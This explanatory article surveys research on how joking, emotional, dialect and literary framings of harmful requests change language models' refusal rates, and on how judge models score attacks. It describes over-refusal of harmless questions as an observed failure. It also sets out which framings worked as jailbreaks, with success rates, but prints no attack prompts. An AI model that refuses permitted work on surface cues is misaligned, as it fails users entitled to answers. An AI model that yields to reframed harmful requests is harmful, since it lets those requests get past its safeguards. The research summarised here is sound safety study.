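# Joking and informal requests to AI models: their effect on refusals, and whether intent can be detected

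## How models learn to refuse and how refusals are measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text, some of which could help a person commit a crime or hurt someone. Developers therefore train their models to refuse harmful requests. Some models refuse less often when the same request is made as a joke, as an emotional appeal or in casual speech. Researchers have tried to measure this effect and to build systems that detect a harmful purpose behind harmless wording. A *joking frame* is humorous wording placed around a request without changing its content. *Register* is the level and manner of language, such as formal, casual, slang or dialect. Most of the measurements come from models older than those in use in December 2026, so each number describes a particular model in a particular year.

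### Teaching refusal

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous range of writing. Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model to refuse or limit harmful requests. In its simplest form, developers collect pairs of prompts and desired answers, then adjust the model until the desired answers become more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that this training minimises, which in simpler notation is

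$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p(a_i \mid q_i)$$

Here *M* is the number of pairs in the training set, *q* is a prompt, *a* is the desired answer to it, and *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. The model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so *p* is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The training set mixes ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts and refusals, and the formula applies to both in the same way, so the model learns a refusal as the likely continuation of a certain kind of prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work showing that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Developers also use preference training, in which people or another AI model compare answers and the training favours the better ones.

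The training pairs don't specify which features of a prompt should lead to a refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, describe a prompt as carrying two signals, its meaning and its surface wording. In a typical safety dataset, the harmful requests also contain alarming words, so a model can learn to refuse by relying on either signal. To see what makes a model rely on wording, they fine-tuned four small base models on 1,024 ordinary pairs and 256 safety pairs, changing only the form of the refusals.

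After training on refusals that opened with a stock apology and then gave reasons, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets. It also complied with only 39% and 41% of the requests in two sets of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When Kim and Kim removed the apology and kept the reasons, compliance with the harmless questions rose to 71% and 60%, while compliance with the harmful requests stayed at 2% in one set and rose to 6% in the other. When the reasons named the requested act, compliance with the harmless questions reached 80% and 72%. These experiments used small models and a few hundred examples, so the results may not hold for commercial training. But since only the form of the refusals changed, the stock apology must account for a good part of the models' reliance on wording.

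Many products add separate classifiers around the model. An input filter screens requests before they reach the model, and an output filter screens answers before they reach the user. A *guard model* is a language model that does this screening. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) described filtering as the most widely used defence in production and recommended combining it with safety training, since an answer in disguised form can get past an output filter. Developers have since moved towards combining defences, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy of defence-in-depth, with safeguards during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. This makes experiments harder to interpret, because a refusal from a commercial chatbot may come from the model or from a filter, while a test on a downloaded model usually measures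 the model alone.

### Words, tone and purpose

It helps to distinguish a request's words, tone and purpose, because they can vary separately. For example, someone whose fern has dried out might ask a chatbot where to dispose of the body. The words are alarming and the tone is joking, but the purpose is only to find out whether a dead fern can go in the compost.

| Request | Alarming words | Joking tone | Harmful purpose |
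|---|---|---|---|
| "I've murdered my fern. Where do I dispose of the body?" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "What kills spider mites on a fern?" | Yes | No | No |
| "My fern is sulking again. What does her ladyship require?" | No | Yes | No |
| "How much salt can a potted fern take?" (from someone who wants to ruin a colleague's plant) | No | No | Yes |

Without the note in brackets, the salt question could just as well come from a gardener with brackish tap water. A model has to infer the asker's purpose from the text and any other information it has about the conversation.

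Test designers face the same difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of encryption code, which a developer may want for security software and a criminal for ransomware. They removed or rewrote such "dual-intent" requests so that hardly anyone would have an innocent reason to make those that remained. This makes the test of refusal cleaner, but it also means that a good score reflects how a model handles requests whose purpose is obvious. The score is little evidence of how the model would handle a *laundered request*, one reworded to hide its harmful purpose.

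Harmless requests that contain alarming words are easier to study. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 harmless questions of ten types, including questions about killing weeds and killing time, and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by small edits. With its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. A Mistral model with no protective instructions refused almost none of the harmless questions, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

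Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model is too sensitive to particular words. The result is commonly called *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Llama 2 partly refused 68% of the prompts that used figures of speech, typically rejecting the literal meaning and then answering the figurative one correctly. The alarming word set off a refusal even though the model could work out what the person meant.

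### Why a joke is deniable

Linguists have long treated joking as a separate mode of speech. The philosopher Paul Grice held that conversation is cooperative, in that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be truthful, relevant and clear. Jokes break that assumption. According to *Humor in Language* (Attardo, 2017), the linguist Victor Raskin in 1985 called cooperative exchanges *bona-fide* communication and classed jokes as *non-bona-fide*. Some linguists dispute that jokes really break cooperation. Attardo considers the most significant objection to be Andrew Goatly's 2012 proposal that humour violates cooperation only briefly, until the joke is clear.

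The separate mode works only if both sides know they are in it. Poplar, in *Framing the Ethical Boundaries of Humor*, calls this shared understanding the "play frame". The understanding is often incomplete outside standard jokes with a punchline. Kotthoff, in *Impoliteness and conversational joking*, notes that speakers often leave open how serious they are, mixing playful elements into partly serious messages.

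That ambiguity makes denial possible, because someone who says a thing in jest has not clearly committed to it. The speaker gets what they asked for if the listener goes along, and can say it was only a joke if the listener objects. That defence may not be believable, particularly when the speaker offers it only after a complaint, but the listener still has to decide how to take the remark.

A joking tone can show that a speaker doesn't mean a claim, but it doesn't make the answer to a request for information any less usable. Someone who asked for instructions as a joke can use them as easily as someone who asked seriously, and so can anyone else who reads them. Even when a model correctly recognises a joke, its decision to answer should still depend on what the answer would make possible.

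### Two explanations of why safety training fails

A *jailbreak* is a modified prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account of these failures, proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work.

*Mismatched generalisation* arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore understand and answer requests in forms it has never seen refused. For example, a model will have read a great many jokes in pretraining, but if its safety examples are mostly blunt, earnest requests, it may not have learned to refuse a harmful request in comic wording.

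*Competing objectives* could explain why a model complies with a joking request even when it has learned that the request is harmful. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. A helpful conversational partner plays along with a joke, and a solemn refusal is an unlikely continuation of a comic exchange, so the training towards a fitting and helpful reply may outweigh the safety training.

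Wei and colleagues tested the two explanations on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Attacks based on these explanations succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. In control tests on GPT-4, the harmful answers stopped when the researchers neutralised the part of a prompt that supposedly created the conflict between objectives.

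These results support the explanations but do not prove them, since an attack can succeed for reasons other than the one its designer intended. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two factors as a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for the failures were not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returned to mismatched generalisation, arguing that safety training uses limited data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it.

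Adding joking requests to the safety data should help if the problem is that they are unfamiliar, but more varied data may not resolve a conflict between training objectives. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models alone would not solve either problem. Mazeika and colleagues later reported results consistent with this. In six model families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no correlation within a family between size and resistance to attack. Resistance differed considerably between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter. Only counting refusals of joking and plain requests cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict fewer refusals of the joking ones. Retraining a model on joking examples, or comparing jokes with an equally unfamiliar style that is not playful, would be more informative.

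### Attack success rate and judge models

The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive an answer judged unsafe. Mazeika and colleagues write it for a single harmful behaviour *y* as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),y\big)$$

where *g* is the method that produces the *N* test prompts *x*, and *f* is the model, whose answers stop after at most *T* tokens. The classifier *c* gives 1 if an answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. For a joking frame, the figure of interest is the difference from the plain wording. If 12 of 100 plain requests receive unsafe answers and 20 of the same 100 do so as jokes, the frame has added eight percentage points.

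The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how answers are scored and how long they are allowed to be. *HarmBench* counts a clear attempt as a success even if the answer contains mistakes, so that a model does not look safe because it is incompetent. It also reports that, with older scoring methods that searched for particular phrases, changing the number of generated tokens could shift ASR by up to 30%, so it fixes the length at 512 tokens.

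The classifier *c* is now usually a *judge model*, a language model that labels answers as safe or unsafe. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. A false positive here is a harmless answer labelled harmful, and a false negative is a harmful answer labelled harmless.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
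|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-matching rules | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time, and the best judges came fairly close to that rate. Llama Guard missed most of the harmful answers, so it would have made almost any model look safe. A newer comparison, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), found that the HarmBench judge was 82.0% accurate and the GPT-4 judge 81.4% accurate on answers from undefended models.

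*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It used 6,642 human labels and found that four judges performed close to chance on answers produced under attack. Even for undisguised requests, the HarmBench judge was right as little as 45% of the time on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% on those from a larger Gemma model. Part of the gap arises because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which excludes the many obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The near-chance figures therefore describe contested answers, but a reported ASR depends on those answers.

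False positives inflate ASR, most of all when an attack makes many attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags any answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. A reported ASR of 60% with a precision of 50% becomes 30%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after correction. The correction doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed. Adding more judges helps little, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

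*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that guard models miss some harmful answers because they treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, even when harmful content follows it. In all seven models tested, an opening refusal could change the label from "harmful" to "harmless". WildGuardMix, one of the training sets examined, had no harmful answers that began with a refusal, so training on it did not teach models to check what follows one.

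### The standard test sets

Studies in this area repeatedly use three collections of harmful requests. AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023, contains short, self-contained harmful instructions. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, in categories from cybercrime to harassment. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful behaviours, each matched with a harmless one on the same topic.

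AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench overlap, so similar results on all three are weaker evidence than they seem. JailbreakBench took 18% of its harmful behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and HarmBench modelled its 200 standard behaviours partly on AdvBench. *Intent Laundering* (2026) criticises AdvBench and HarmBench for near-duplicates and heavy use of *trigger cues*, words with an openly negative or sensitive meaning that tend to set off refusals.

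Benchmarks can also become outdated. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* sent the JailbreakBench requests to models undisguised and found a considerable ASR on older models and a nonzero ASR on newer ones, possibly because some of the requests no longer violate current safety policies. An ASR for joking requests therefore means little without the ASR for the same requests in plain words, measured with the same model and judge.

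## A 2025 test of joking requests on four open models

Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Using Humor to Bypass Safety Guardrails in Large Language Models*, compared joking and plain versions of 920 harmful requests: 100 from JailbreakBench, 520 from AdvBench and 300 from HEx-PHI (Qi et al., 2024). He gave each request to four open models, which anyone can download and run, first in its plain form and then with the same wording inside a fixed joking frame. Researchers had noticed joking requests before. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, relates them to the category "Joking Pretext" in a 2024 study. But Cisneros-Velarde knew of no earlier work that had concentrated on humour.

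The models were Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, released between December 2023 and March 2025. Each model was tested on three test sets with four versions of the joking frame that differed in one detail, which gave 48 comparisons with the plain requests. As a control, Cisneros-Velarde also ran each version without the joking elements. He set the models' temperature to zero, so they always picked the most probable next token, and he notes that the effect could be sensitive to this setting.

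Llama 3.3 70B judged the answers. It was instructed to label an answer unsafe only if it gave specific harmful details that addressed the request, and to look for such details even in a comic answer. The table shows the percentage of requests that received an answer judged unsafe, with the lowest and highest results among the four versions of the frame.

| Model | Test set | Plain request | Frame without joking | Joking frame |
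|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | JailbreakBench | 0 | 1–6 | 13–49 |
| | AdvBench | 0.19 | 0–3.27 | 18.65–56.54 |
| | HEx-PHI | 6.33 | 0.33–7.00 | 20.00–52.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | JailbreakBench | 5 | 2–4 | 14–33 |
| | AdvBench | 2.50 | 0.58–1.35 | 11.35–31.73 |
| | HEx-PHI | 7.00 | 5.67–8.67 | 31.67–44.00 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | JailbreakBench | 36 | 5–9 | 24–43 |
| | AdvBench | 21.73 | 1.35–3.08 | 16.54–41.54 |
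| | HEx-PHI | 29.67 | 7.00–10.33 | 36.67–46.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | JailbreakBench | 5 | 4–7 | 4–8 |
| | AdvBench | 2.69 | 1.54–4.42 | 1.92–5.96 |
| | HEx-PHI | 6.00 | 6.33–10.00 | 9.00–14.00 |

### Large differences between models

The joking version drew more unsafe answers than the plain request in 42 of the 48 comparisons, but the size of the effect varied widely. Gemma gave unsafe answers to one of the 520 AdvBench requests in plain form and to 294 with the most effective version of the joking frame. Llama 3.3 70B went from 14 to 31. Using the best of four versions somewhat overstates the frame's effect, but the averages over all four show a similar pattern, with rates of unsafe answers on AdvBench of about 40% for Gemma, 30% for Mixtral, 24% for Llama 3.1 8B and 4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

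The 48 comparisons are also not fully independent, because they reuse the same requests and JailbreakBench overlaps with AdvBench. JailbreakBench has only 100 requests, so the rise from 5% to 8% on Llama 3.3 70B is a difference of three requests.

Gemma and the two Llama models were almost equally safe when AdvBench requests were worded plainly, with ASRs between 0.19% and 2.69%. Under the most effective joking version, their ASRs ranged from 5.96% to 56.54%. Gemma had the lowest ASR on plain requests but the highest on joking ones, so testing only plain requests would not have revealed its weakness. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, because the 27-billion-parameter Gemma did worse than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The larger Llama resisted joking requests far better than the smaller one, but the two come from different releases, so their training may also differ.

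The joking versions contained the original requests word for word, including any alarming words. A model that refused purely because of those words would have refused the joking versions too. Gemma's results therefore suggest that its refusals depended on more than the words in the request, and that something in the joking frame could outweigh those words.

### Taking the joking out

Some of the frame's wording is not humorous and could have caused the effect by itself, so Cisneros-Velarde also tested the versions without the joking. The success rate fell in 45 of 48 cases, stayed level in one, and rose in two, both on Llama 3.3 70B, where the joking frame had had little effect. On Gemma, the success rate of the version that had reached 56.54% on AdvBench dropped to 3.27%.

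This is good evidence that the joking elements mattered, at least for Gemma, Mixtral and the smaller Llama, but weaker evidence that *humour* did. The joking elements were also informal, and the control removed them all together. The experiment did not include a casual version without humour, which would have helped to separate the effects of humour and informality.

The control also turned up something that the paper leaves largely unexplored. In 27 of the 48 comparisons, the frame without joking did worse than the plain request. On Mixtral it did so in all 12, and on JailbreakBench the fall was from 36% to between 5% and 9%. So the rest of the frame has effects of its own, and comparing a joking request with a plain one mixes those effects with the effect of the joking. For one version on Mixtral, the JailbreakBench figures were 36% for the plain request, 9% for the frame without joking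 and 43% for the joking frame. The difference between joking and plain then splits into two parts:

$$43-36=\underbrace{(9-36)}_{\text{rest of the frame}}+\underbrace{(43-9)}_{\text{joking elements}}=-27+34=7$$

The joking elements contributed much more than the headline gain of seven percentage points. On Llama 3.3 70B, however, they contributed less than the total gain. The plain request scored 2.69% on AdvBench, while the same version of the frame scored 4.23% without joking and 5.96% with it, so nearly half of the small gain came from the rest of the frame.

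Mixtral on JailbreakBench was the only case where most of the joking versions drew fewer unsafe answers than the plain request. Cisneros-Velarde suggests this is because Mixtral, as far as he knew, had received no safety training, so a joke had no safeguards to get past and could only distract the model from requests it would have answered anyway. But if humour were the distraction, removing it should have brought the score back up towards 36%, and in his own control the score fell to single figures. The wording that remained seems a likelier cause, though it isn't clear why it had so strong an effect. It is also a little odd that a model with no safety training gave no unsafe answer to 64 of the 100 plain requests. Some of those answers may have been too vague for the judge to count as unsafe.

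Other researchers have found that wrapping a request can lower the rate of unsafe answers. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with plain requests and with the same requests under attack. The overall rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The researchers consider several explanations, including real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompt, errors by the judges, and refusals triggered by how the attack looked rather than what it asked for. Any of these could apply to Mixtral. The researchers keep the attacks secret to limit misuse, so the benchmark can't serve as a second test of joking.

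### Adding more jokes

Cisneros-Velarde tested whether adding more humour to the original frame would make it work better. One form put extra material before the frame in a single message, and the other also built up to it over two earlier messages. Each form had seven versions, which gave 84 comparisons with the original frame. The three-message form did better than the original in 4 of them, and the single-message form did better in 10 according to the published table, or 9 according to the paper's text. He suggests that a joking request succeeds when humour and the request are in balance, and that too much humour distracts the model from the request.

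The results do show that adding material usually lowered success. They give much less support to the idea that the *humour* in that material was responsible. Take the version of the frame that worked best on AdvBench:

| Model | Original joking frame | Extra joke, one message | Extra joke, three messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.54% | 52.69% | 40.96% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 41.54% | 38.27% | 9.04% |

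Adding the extra joke within the same message caused a drop of only three or four points. Most of the total drop came from spreading the exchange over several messages, which changes the structure of the conversation as well as the amount of joking.

For four of the seven versions, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the extra passage, and only half of these passages were meant to be funny. If the balance theory is right and too much humour distracts a model, the funny passages should have done worse than the otherwise similar plain ones. Across 48 such pairs, the funny passage did better in 28, worse in 18 and the same in 2. Adding a plain passage to the original frame lowered success in 45 of 48 cases and left it unchanged in 3, so extra text reduced success whether or not it was meant to be funny. The paper does not measure how funny the passages were, so the balance theory could still be right, but a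 simpler explanation is that a longer lead-in weakens the frame.

### The judge and the missing harmless jokes

A single model judged every answer, including its own. An earlier Llama of the same size was among the best judges in the JailbreakBench comparison, but it had different instructions and was not judging comic answers specifically. Cisneros-Velarde reports no human check. Comic answers are hard to label because a model can also refuse with a joke, as Wu, Gao and colleagues train models to do in *HumorReject*. A judge could mistake a joking refusal for help, or harmful help for harmless fun. Maple and colleagues found that their judge models tended to label safe answers unsafe, and that kind of error would inflate the results for joking requests here.

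Judge error might explain the small effect on Llama 3.3 70B, but only a very large error could explain large effects such as Gemma's. If the judge was right about only half of the answers it flagged, the correction used in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would lower Gemma's rate from 56.54% to about 28%, still far above 0.19%. The same correction would lower Llama's rate from 5.96% to about 3%, close to its uncorrected rate for plain requests.

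Llama 3.3 70B's low score is also less reliable because the model judged its own answers, and a model that fails to recognize harm when writing a joke might also fail to recognize it when judging that joke. Running a second judge from another developer on the answers already collected would be an easy way to check.

The experiment also contains no harmless joking requests. A model can score well on harmful jokes because it recognises the harm or because it is wary of odd, playful prompts in general. In the second case, it might also refuse the person with the dead fern. The results don't show which is true of Llama 3.3 70B. The harmless requests in JailbreakBench could have provided material to test this.

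Cisneros-Velarde suggests that the cause is mismatched generalisation, assuming that safety training included no humorous requests. He presents this as a hypothesis and did not test it by examining the models' training data or retraining a model on joking examples. The models tended to reply in a joking tone, which fits another explanation, competing objectives, at least as well. He suggests adding joking requests to safety training and also proposes several ways to check a request before answering it, but he tests none of these measures. He tried to notify the models' developers in May 2025.

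### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment, with its plain requests and controls, on models from 2026. The closest test is in a study of automated attacks, *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which included the joking method as one of 47 published jailbreaks and tried it with 50 AdvBench requests on each of four models. The method succeeded with none of the requests on Qwen3.7 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.6 Luna, and with five (10%) on DeepSeek V4 Flash, for an average of 2.5%.

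That is far below Gemma's results in 2025, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because Ma and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting an answer as a success only if the judge gave it the top score on a five-point scale. They also give no results for the same requests in plain form, so we can't tell whether joking raised the rate. If the new models are more resistant, their developers may have improved safety training in general or trained against this particular frame, which had been public for more than a year.

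The second possibility matters because a model that resists one published wording may not resist others. After an AI agent revised the method, its average score was 34%, almost entirely because of Qwen and DeepSeek, while GPT-OSS stayed at zero and GPT-5.6 Luna reached 2%. The agent could change more than the joking, so the 34% can't be attributed to humour. But the result makes the near-zero scores for the original wording poor evidence that Qwen3.7 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Flash would refuse a harmful request phrased as a different joke.

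## Emotional tone, dialect and literary style

Joking is one of many ways to change how a request sounds without changing what it asks for. If fear, politeness or dialect also weaken refusals, joking requests may be one case of a general sensitivity to style, and training a model on harmful jokes would fix only a small part of the problem. Tests of other styles won't reveal any effect specific to humour. Researchers have tested emotional tones, dialects and literary styles, and one group changed the style of the models' own writing.

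### Eleven tones

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, put 512 harmful requests to sixteen models in eleven emotional and social tones. They took 200 requests from HarmBench and 156 each from two other public collections, MultiJail and JailbreakHub. They made two versions of each request in each tone, one by placing the original wording inside a fixed sentence and the other by having GPT-4.1 reword the whole request. Humour was not among the tones, and they list humour and sarcasm as gaps in their study.

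The table shows the percentage of requests that received an unsafe answer for each tone. The last column leaves out HarmBench requests that drew an unsafe answer when worded plainly. The row for plain wording shows the mean of the rates published for the sixteen models.

| Tone | HarmBench | MultiJail | JailbreakHub | HarmBench, new failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 9.0 |
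| Fearful | 13.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 9.7 |
| Compassionate | 12.2 | 6.7 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| *Plain wording* | *10.4* | *4.9* | *32.1* | |
| Sad | 9.8 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 6.3 |
| Polite | 7.8 | 4.4 | 11.7 | 3.3 |
| Flattering | 7.3 | 5.1 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| Desperate | 4.7 | 4.0 | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| Hostile | 4.4 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Threatening | 2.8 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| Scolding | 2.7 | 2.6 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3 | 2.7 | 10.6 | 1.2 |

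On HarmBench, a fearful request was three times as likely to succeed as a hostile one. Panda and Rai suggest that models learn to associate curiosity, politeness and vulnerability with people who deserve help. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Desperate requests also did poorly, even though desperation is a kind of vulnerability. The unfriendly tones may also have made the models more wary than plain wording did.

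Only three tones had a higher success rate than plain wording on HarmBench. On JailbreakHub, every tone lowered the rate, from 32.1% to between 9.7% and 12.8%. It would be strange for compassion and threats to reduce it by nearly the same large amount. Panda and Rai may have calculated the rates for tones and models differently, so the ranking of the tones is more reliable than the differences between the tones and plain wording.

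The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 57 percentage points, comes from Llama 3.2 3B on HarmBench. It appears to count a request as successful if any of the eleven tones worked. Panda and Rai write that such rises show "at least one linguistic style" getting through, and the averages across the models (about 20% for the fixed sentences and 36% for the reworded requests) are well above the rate for any single tone.

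Eleven attempts will succeed more often than one even if tone makes no difference. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be

$$1-(1-0.04)^{11}\approx 0.36$$

Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the inflation would be smaller than this. Comparing the eleven tones with eleven neutral rewordings would have been fairer.

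### Model size

The same way of counting applies to the results for individual models, which still allow a comparison between sizes. These are the HarmBench figures for the two families with the most models:

| Model | Plain | Fixed sentence, any tone | Reworded, any tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 35.5% | 45.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 12.5% | 15.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.5% | 18.5% | 45.5% |
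| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.0% | 19.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5% | 3.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.0% | 3.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.5% | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 62.0% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5% | 23.5% | 63.0% |

Panda and Rai call the weakness "scaling-resistant". That fits the Llama models, where the largest did about as badly as the 3-billion-parameter one, although the models come from three different releases. In the Qwen family, the larger models were clearly safer. With the fixed sentences, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen gave unsafe answers to five of the 200 requests across all eleven tones, compared with three in plain wording. The unsafe-answer rates of the two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4, rose from 9% and 14% to about 28% on the reworded requests.

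The reworded requests usually did better than the fixed sentences, but they test tone less cleanly. Although GPT-4.1 had instructions to preserve the meaning, rewording a request to sound more fearful can also soften it or drop an alarming word. The fixed sentences leave the request unchanged, so any effect must come from the text around it.

GPT-4.1 also judged the answers, with instructions to label an answer unethical if it contained harmful, offensive or biased content. This is a looser standard than whether the answer carried out the request. Panda and Rai compared its labels with those of two people on 400 answers and found 92.5% agreement. But all 400 were answers to plain requests, so the check doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 judges a sympathetic reply to someone who sounds afraid.

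### Distress and harmless requests

A more tightly controlled experiment found that emotion had almost no effect on compliance with harmful requests. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, collected 512 harmful and harmless requests from four public test sets and put a statement of personal distress before each one, leaving the request unchanged. They used half the requests to develop their method and the other half to measure the effect. When the statement was added, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmful requests stayed at 0%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 0% to 0.52%.

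The distress had more effect on harmless requests. The share that received no real answer rose from 18.23% to 21.35% on Llama and from 5.73% to 22.92% on Qwen. In some of these cases, the model offered comfort and ignored the question. This fails users who are upset because they need the information, and it suggests that making models warier of emotional language could also cause harm.

Both experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B. Panda and Rai's fixed emotional sentences raised its attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench from 2.5% to 10.5%, but a statement of distress had no effect in Miao and colleagues' experiment. The difference could come from the eleven attempts, from how each study expressed emotion, or from the judges. Whatever the reason, sounding upset doesn't reliably get a model to answer a harmful request.

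### Dialect

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, report a "dialect jailbreak" that reduced refusals to near zero. They gave about 2,200 prompts to two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, under six conditions. In three, the user stated an identity in standard English. In the other three, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard American English. Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come only from Gemma.

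| Condition | Refusals out of 2,201 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Says he is Black | 637 | 28.9% |
| Says he is White | 455 | 20.7% |
| Says he is Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% |
| No stated identity, AAVE | 119 | 5.4% |
| No stated identity, standard English | 100 | 4.5% |
| No stated identity, Singlish | 18 | 0.8% |

The large fall in refusals comes from comparing users who wrote in dialect with users who stated their identity. Users who wrote in AAVE were refused slightly more often than users who wrote in standard English without stating an identity, and only Singlish lowered the rate. The paper also reports a 99.88% fall in the odds of refusal, but that estimate counts standard English without a stated identity among the "implicit" conditions, so it mostly measures the effect of leaving out the stated identity. In the raw figures, refusals fell from 22.8% across the three conditions with a stated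 identity to 3.6% across the three without one.

The prompts weren't harmful either. They were the openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, which the model had to finish in one sentence. Only the instruction was in dialect. Of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals, 1,705 were "soft" ones, such as asking for the full prompt, which is a fairly reasonable response to half a sentence. Gemma declined outright in only 38 of 13,206 responses, including five for standard English without an identity, three for AAVE and two for Singlish.

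Haq and Saldías reply that the prompts were the same in every condition, so a real need for clarification would have been equally common in each. They found 706 prompts that Gemma completed in some conditions but not in others. This is good evidence that stating an identity changed Gemma's behaviour and that users who said they were Black got the worst service, but it is not evidence that a safety mechanism caused the difference or that dialect can get past one.

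Haq and Saldías also compared the tone of the answers with that of the original Wikipedia text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers to AAVE and Singlish were 0.006 and 0.016 more negative than the answers to standard English. They interpret this as a loss of protective filtering, though the differences are very small. Haq and Saldías say the synthetic dialect instructions may not represent how native speakers write. They leave malicious requests to future research.

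Dialect alone did little to make harmful requests succeed. In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026), translating 50 AdvBench requests into Shanghainese, Cantonese or classical Chinese gave attack success rates of 0% to 8% on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner, compared with 0% to 2% for the English originals.

### Literary style

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest difference between plain and restyled requests. A language model rewrote harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety test set from the industry consortium MLCommons, in five literary and scholarly styles. Across 31 models, the ASR was 3.84% for the plain requests and 55.14% for the rewritten ones, ranging from 36.83% for the least effective style to 64.68% for the most effective.

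The results varied greatly between developers. Anthropic's models had the lowest ASR on rewritten requests, at 16.73%, followed by MiniMax's at 29.24%. OpenAI's and Qwen's were around 42%, and several developers' models exceeded 65%. The increase over plain requests ranged from 14 percentage points for Anthropic to 72.5 for Moonshot AI. Some developers have evidently made their models much more resistant than others, but even Anthropic's ASR on rewritten requests was several times the average for plain requests.

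The weakness appeared across several kinds of harm. The attack success rate was 57.47% for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 56.46% for cyberattacks and 54.71% for harmful manipulation.

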